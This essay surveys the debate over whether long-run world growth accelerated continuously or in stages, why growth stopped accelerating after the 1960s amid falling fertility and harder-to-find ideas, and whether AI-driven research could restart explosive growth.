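Garfinkel conceded that he had never stated what result would count in favour of the hyperbola. He then proposed that the estimated exponent should not be significantly below 0.5, given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a realistic treatment of shocks. His interval for the data up to 1700 ends at about 0.5, so the result is borderline. He also warned that his simple errors might have affected it.

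Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed about which centuries' data can test Kremer's theory. Garfinkel thought that almost only the pre-industrial figures could, since growth rose afterwards under every theory. Roodman replied that economists had developed the theory of growth through ideas to explain modern economies, so modern data can test it too. Both points hold, since modern data can show whether more researchers produce more ideas, while only pre-industrial data can show whether growth was already accelerating when the Industrial Revolution began.

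Roodman also asked for an equation that derives the stages from the state of the economy, since Hanson's modes depend only on the date. Richard Day and Jean-Luc Walter had already worked on this problem in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*. In their model, population, technology and social infrastructure interact, and the economy can switch phases or collapse. They also calculated the probability of each kind of history. Their model shows that a theory of stages is possible, but generating realistic scenarios is a much weaker test than Roodman's, which assigns a probability to every observation.

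### A disputed estimate for AD 1

Christiano argued that regressions on short periods pick up too much noise and that widely spaced dates are more informative. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. In Kremer's series it rose about 40-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold rise, close enough to the recorded 40-fold rise that growth could have been constant. Christiano therefore accepted that a factor-of-two error in the figure for AD 1 would remove this evidence for acceleration.

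Raising one population estimate by 36% is enough to make growth across the whole farming era look steady instead of accelerating. Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500 give growth of 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.061% afterwards. Replacing his AD 1 figure with the HYDE estimate of 232 million gives growth of 0.040% a year in both periods.

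Christiano still preferred the continuous curve, for reasons that do not depend on that number. Three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. They also fit badly after 1500, where the data are best. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years each doubling of De Long's output series took after AD 1: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling took 20 years. A jump from one steady rate to another would not produce such a long run of shrinking doubling times.

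The curve could also reflect a gradual change of stage, and its shape after 1500 has other possible explanations. Garfinkel pointed out that maize and potatoes from the Americas let farmers in Europe and China cultivate poor land, a one-time boost to population that had nothing to do with a rising rate of invention. Christiano found a break between foraging and farming believable. If people find some of their food and grow the rest, and only the grown part expands quickly, total growth speeds up sharply when the grown part becomes the larger one. He saw no equally simple reason for a break when industry arrived.

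### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the accelerating curve to argue that a large jump in growth this century is plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he judged the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to continuous acceleration. If growth had instead come in separate modes, he thought his conclusions would still look about right, though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. Hanson's modes also suggest that another jump is possible, and models of growth through ideas do not depend on ancient population figures. Karnofsky also raised the possibility that growth accelerated in some periods and followed distinct modes in others.

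The difference between the two descriptions may be small for a forecaster, but it is larger for anyone explaining the past. If growth was steady for six thousand years while population rose a hundredfold, the feedback loop between people and ideas was either much weaker than in Kremer's model or offset by something else, such as discoveries becoming harder to make.

### What would tell them apart

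The most direct evidence would be growth rates within the farming era. In Kremer's data, population grew 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500. The growth rate should have risen about 11-fold if β were 0.55, and stayed roughly the same if growth came in stages. Existing estimates are too rough to distinguish these two cases, because over a thousand years a 50% error in one total is enough to make growth of 0.04% a year look like 0.08%.

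Regional data could help distinguish the two models even without accurate totals. If a new way of living sets the growth rate, each region should speed up when it adopts farming and then grow at a steady rate, whatever its population. If the feedback loop sets the rate, growth should keep rising as the number of people in contact rises. For this test, archaeologists would need to date the start of intensive farming independently of the population surge, and Garfinkel was unsure whether they do. If they chose the date because the population surged, the stage model would be true by definition.

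Forecasting tests could also distinguish a stage model from a continuous curve. One would fit both to the data before a given date, score each on the probability it gave to the next century's data, and repeat this for later dates. Extra parameters would raise a model's score only if they improved its forecasts. The stage model would need a rule for when a new stage begins, which Hanson's lacks, and the continuous model would need shocks that last longer than those in Roodman's. Christiano expected Roodman's curve to beat separate exponentials on Chinese population data, but this was a prediction, not the result of such a test.

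Work since 2021 suggests a mixture of steady growth and acceleration, as Karnofsky mentioned. Yakovenko found steady exponential growth until about 3000 BC, then gentle acceleration until the break around 1700. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also reported early stretches of exponential growth, which fits this pattern. However, both Yakovenko and Drozd-Rzoska's team chose the boundaries after seeing the data, and the steady stretches may come from how compilers filled gaps. English productivity growth, which is far better documented, seems to have sped up in steps, but the date of each step is uncertain by decades.

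Recent evidence also challenges the idea that industry is a steady exponential stage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity across countries and periods tends to rise by a constant absolute amount. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. If so, constant percentage growth describes even the best-measured era poorly, and the smooth growth of total output must come partly from more workers and more capital. Anyone who models history as exponential stages would then have to explain why the last stage is slowing down, just as anyone who fits a hyperbola has to explain why the acceleration stopped.

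## Since the 1960s: why the acceleration ended

The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, and growth in world output stopped accelerating soon afterwards. An explanation of the earlier acceleration based on the population–technology loop must also explain why it ended, preferably without an assumption that applies only to recent decades, which have the best data.

### Births, deaths and output since 1960

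Global population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). Roodman dates the peak to 1968, but the exact year matters little because growth was close to 2% for much of that decade. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives a population of 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth of 0.83% for the year.

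Demographers call this pattern the demographic transition. Death rates fall first and birth rates later, so population grows fastest in between. The table's birth rates come from *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Life expectancy and the growth rate for 1950 come from StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*, and the death rates are the birth rates minus the growth rates.

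| | 1950 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Births per 100 people a year | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Deaths per 100 people a year (implied) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Population growth per year | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Life expectancy at birth | 46 years | 74 years |

Women had about 5.3 children each in 1963 and have about 2.2 now. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s and puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people. Most of the remaining growth will come from the large number of young people alive today, whose children will add to the population even if each couple has only two.

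The peak may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it around 2056, at about 9 billion people, as reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). They estimate that the world needs 2.2 births per woman to keep its population constant, allowing for higher child mortality in poor countries, and that fertility has probably already fallen below that. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. Those countries may not be typical, and estimates of world fertility are too rough to show whether it is now above or below 2.2. But in both their forecast and the UN's, growth keeps slowing until the peak.

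Output growth has slowed less. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) projected that growth would average 2.5% a year in the 2020s, the slowest decade since the 1960s. The Bank has since put growth at 2.9% for 2025 and forecast 2.5% for 2026, according to CBA Newsroom's *World Bank expects weakest global growth since pandemic* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives higher figures, 3.5% and 3.1%, because it gives more weight to poorer countries, where prices are lower and growth is faster. On either measure, income per person is still rising by roughly 2% a year.

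The weak decade is poor evidence about the long run because a pandemic and a war that raised energy prices account for part of it. The lack of any acceleration over sixty years is much better evidence. In the series Paul Christiano used, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years. With a growth exponent β of 0.55, the next doubling should have taken about ten years, but it took 20. Roodman adds that output held up partly because countries such as China were catching up with richer ones, which can't go on forever.

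### A broken link or a refuted theory

A defender of the feedback loop can argue that one link in it stopped working. Extra output used to lead to a larger population, but then people began having fewer children as their incomes rose. In Kremer's fuller model, the loop itself causes this change by raising incomes. On this view, the theory was right for the period in which its assumptions held.

A critic can object that any theory will survive if its defenders may drop half of it whenever it doesn't fit the data. The exception covers the decades when population and output are best measured, and Kremer added it 25 years after growth had peaked, so he did not predict the slowdown.

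The defence is reasonable for births, because the broken link is directly observable. Birth rates fell while incomes rose, and this evidence doesn't depend on any view about ancient populations or where ideas come from. But the explanation for the fall is less certain. If higher income caused it, fertility should stay high in poor countries until they become richer.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, by contrast, attribute the current fall in fertility to trends specific to each country. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they fit a model with one shared trend to fertility in 236 countries since 1950. The shared trend peaked in 1978. Of the country-specific trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. Most of the fall has been in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They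 found that income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and the move to cities do not account for the pattern. They suggest that modern life itself has made having a third child harder and remaining childless easier.

Theories based on parents' income and time, such as those of Kremer, Jones, and Galor and Weil, may therefore explain why births fell in Europe and North America but not why they are falling in countries that are still fairly poor. One could keep the loop by arguing that births fall because of technology rather than wealth, since contraceptives, medicines and ways of life spread faster than income does. That is plausible, but nobody has specified this link as exactly as Kremer specified the one it would replace.

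The other half of the loop, the effect of people on ideas, is a better test because it should have continued after births fell. Technology should then still depend on the number of researchers, with the same constants that explain the earlier acceleration. If the modern constants differ, a change in birth rates cannot be the whole explanation.

### Ideas that take more researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. They split growth into two factors:

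growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

In Kremer's simple model, each researcher adds the same percentage to technology, so research productivity, meaning productivity growth per unit of research effort, is constant. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort across the US economy as spending on research and other intellectual products divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or by 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

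That average could hide constant productivity in each field if researchers spread over more and more fields, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual products.

| Case | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 5.1% |
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Firms, on average | about 10% |

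Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep growth steady.

Falling births therefore cannot be the only reason the acceleration ended. American research effort grew at twice the peak growth rate of world population, yet technological progress did not speed up. Each improvement must also have become harder to achieve. With these diminishing returns, as in Kremer's fuller model, technology's growth rate falls towards zero once research effort stops growing.

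These estimates are hard to reconcile with a single law. In Kremer's research equation, ψ measures how research output responds to the number of people and φ how it responds to existing technology. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) summarises the case studies in a form that implies φ is about −2 if ψ is 1, or about −1 if ψ is 3/4. The table shows the growth exponent, β = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), for both pairs of values. For 1−α, the importance of land, it uses Kremer's value of 1/3 and the 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England.

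| Research equation | β with land at 1/3 | β with land at 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| ψ = 1, φ = −2 | 0 | −0.62 |
| ψ = 3/4, φ = −1 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

With the modern constants, growth would hardly have accelerated before 1800, or would have slowed down, even though every gain in output went to supporting more people. Matching Roodman's historical estimate of 0.55 would require a φ of about −0.35 if ψ is 1 and land's share is 1/3. The feedback loop therefore fails as a law with fixed constants, but it can still hold if the constants changed, with ideas easier to find in the farming era than in the twentieth century.

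Measurement problems may explain some of the gap. The American figures include spending on books, music and films, which adds little to measured productivity. They also leave out farmers and craftsmen who improved their tools while working, so a shift from informal tinkering to paid research would look like growth in effort. Both problems affect the figures for crops and chips less. But chips may be an extreme case, because Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so quickly.

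Others object to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips have become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again takes more people. This disagreement is mostly about units. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so their finding is that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which they admit would be a more accurate way to put it.

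It is less clear why output per researcher has fallen. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers divide their time between making discoveries and catching up on everyone else's. The more researchers there are, the more time each spends catching up, so output per researcher falls even if the remaining ideas are no harder. If crowding is the problem, each remaining researcher becomes more productive as the population shrinks, whereas a smaller population would not make the remaining discoveries any easier.

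### Growth with fewer people

Most growth models assume that population is constant or rising. Jones asked what happens if it falls forever instead. If population shrinks by 1% a year, all future person-years add up to only 100 times today's population, as many as a constant population would live in a century. If ideas come from people, only a limited number of further ideas will appear, and income per person levels off while the population dwindles. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

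The table applies his formulas to an economy in which income per person initially grows by 1% a year. In the first two rows, each person adds a constant percentage to technology. In the last two, ψ is 1 and φ is −2.

| Ideas | Population | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 100 years | Income in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harder | Constant | 1% | 1% | No limit |
| No harder | Falls 1% a year | 0.61% | 0.37% | 2.7 times today's |
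| Harder | Constant | 0.40% | 0.25% | No limit |
| Harder | Falls 1% a year | 0.28% | 0.13% | 1.6 times today's |

When ideas get harder to find, growth fades even if population is constant. A falling population makes it fade faster and puts a ceiling on income. With the alternative values, ψ = 3/4 and φ = −1, the ceiling is about 1.9 times today's income.

Jones finds it implausible that a smaller population would have more machines and buildings per person, because capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year while population is likely to fall by 1% or less, so the stock of capital has time to shrink along with the workforce. A larger share of people could go into research, and countries that have contributed few ideas so far could contribute more. These changes could keep research effort growing for decades, though neither share can rise above 100%.

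Jones also let parents choose how many children to have. In that version, even the best policy can fail if a society adopts it after its population has shrunk for too long. The formulas make the outcome look much more certain than it is, since nobody knows whether fertility will stay low for centuries. Jones notes that groups with large families may come to make up more of the population.

The main recent evidence on the other side is *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026), which compared countries from 1950 to 2020 and 722 local labour markets in the United States. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per worker in 2020, and their total output was no lower despite their smaller workforces. Countries with lower birth rates also patented more labour-saving inventions and had faster productivity growth.

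Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this to firms inventing and adopting machines when young workers are scarce. Evidence from deaths in the Second World War also suggests that the effect came from the loss of young people, not of population as such. Boserup made a similar argument about villages where land was scarce and people were plentiful. The finding is good evidence that a country with few births need not grow slowly, but it does not show that the world would have as many ideas with fewer people. A country with a shrinking workforce can buy or copy machines that larger countries developed. Jones argues that, because ideas spread, the population that matters is that of all the countries that create them. The world as a whole has no outside source of ideas, and it has never had a long decline in population while it had a modern research sector.

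### Could machines close the loop again?

Higher output still funds more researchers, but only by moving people into research from other work. The writer Scott Alexander, building on a conversation with Christiano, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove this limit. Before industrialization, higher output fed more people, some of whom became inventors. Later, the gains went into machines that could replace farm workers but not inventors. If machines could do research, more output would again mean more researchers, even without population growth. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion in growth.

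We can use Roodman's model to check whether the links are strong enough. Davidson calculates from the American data that growth accelerates only if the exponents on the inputs that respond to output add up to more than 0.75. Without population, they add up to only 0.6. Machines that could do everything workers do would restore labour's 0.3 and bring the total to 0.9, so growth would accelerate again. Machines that took over only half of labour's role would bring it to exactly 0.75, which is not quite enough. The argument therefore holds only if AI replaces most human work rather than just helping with it.

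This loop is fairly slow, because output has to become chips, power stations and robots before the new researchers can start. AI could also improve its own software on existing computers. AI systems already write code for their successors and run experiments on them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analyses this faster loop in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If A is the efficiency of the software and C the amount of computing power, the computers can run C·A digital researchers. In the notation used for Kremer's equation, efficiency then improves at the rate

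dA/dt = g·(C·A)^ψ·A^φ.

With C fixed, the powers of A add up to ψ + φ, and the process runs away only if the sum is above 1. With the values from Bloom and colleagues' case studies, the sum is −1 or −0.25, so growth from this loop would fade. But software may be much easier to improve than seeds or medicines, and digital researchers may duplicate or dilute one another's work less than people do. The strength of the loop therefore depends on the φ for AI software, which may be quite different from the φ for the rest of the economy. Ord also notes that the equation is something of a lower bound, because it counts only efficiency and AI systems could become more intelligent too.

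*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that for technology to advance ten times as fast as now, research effort would have to grow about 40% a year in the long run, and around 100% a year to reach that speed without a long delay. No human population could grow that fast, but the number of digital researchers might, for as long as factories could supply the chips to run them.

Experiments are one obstacle. A drug trial takes years and a crop takes a season to grow, however many researchers work on the results. In AI research, experiments run on the same computers as the digital researchers, so more researchers leave less computing power for testing their ideas. This would lower ψ in Ord's equation, making a runaway less likely. Physical production is another obstacle, mainly to the slower loop. When Roodman's simulation included limited natural resources, explosive growth exhausted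 the resources and output collapsed.

Ord's own main objection concerns the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes. Growth can reach a singularity only if this time shrinks towards zero. Suppose each AI system designs its successor in half the time its own design took, starting with 12 months. The steps take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into two years. If every system also needs two months of training and testing that nobody can shorten, the steps take 14, 8, 5 months and so on, approaching two months. About twelve new systems would appear in the first four years, and six a year after that.

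A fixed minimum time per generation rules out the singularity but still allows extremely fast growth. Six generations of improvement a year could change the economy beyond recognition, so the objection only partly answers the concern behind the mathematics. World output has not accelerated in this way yet. In its forecast for 2026, the IMF says investment in AI is supporting demand but leaves open whether it will raise productivity.
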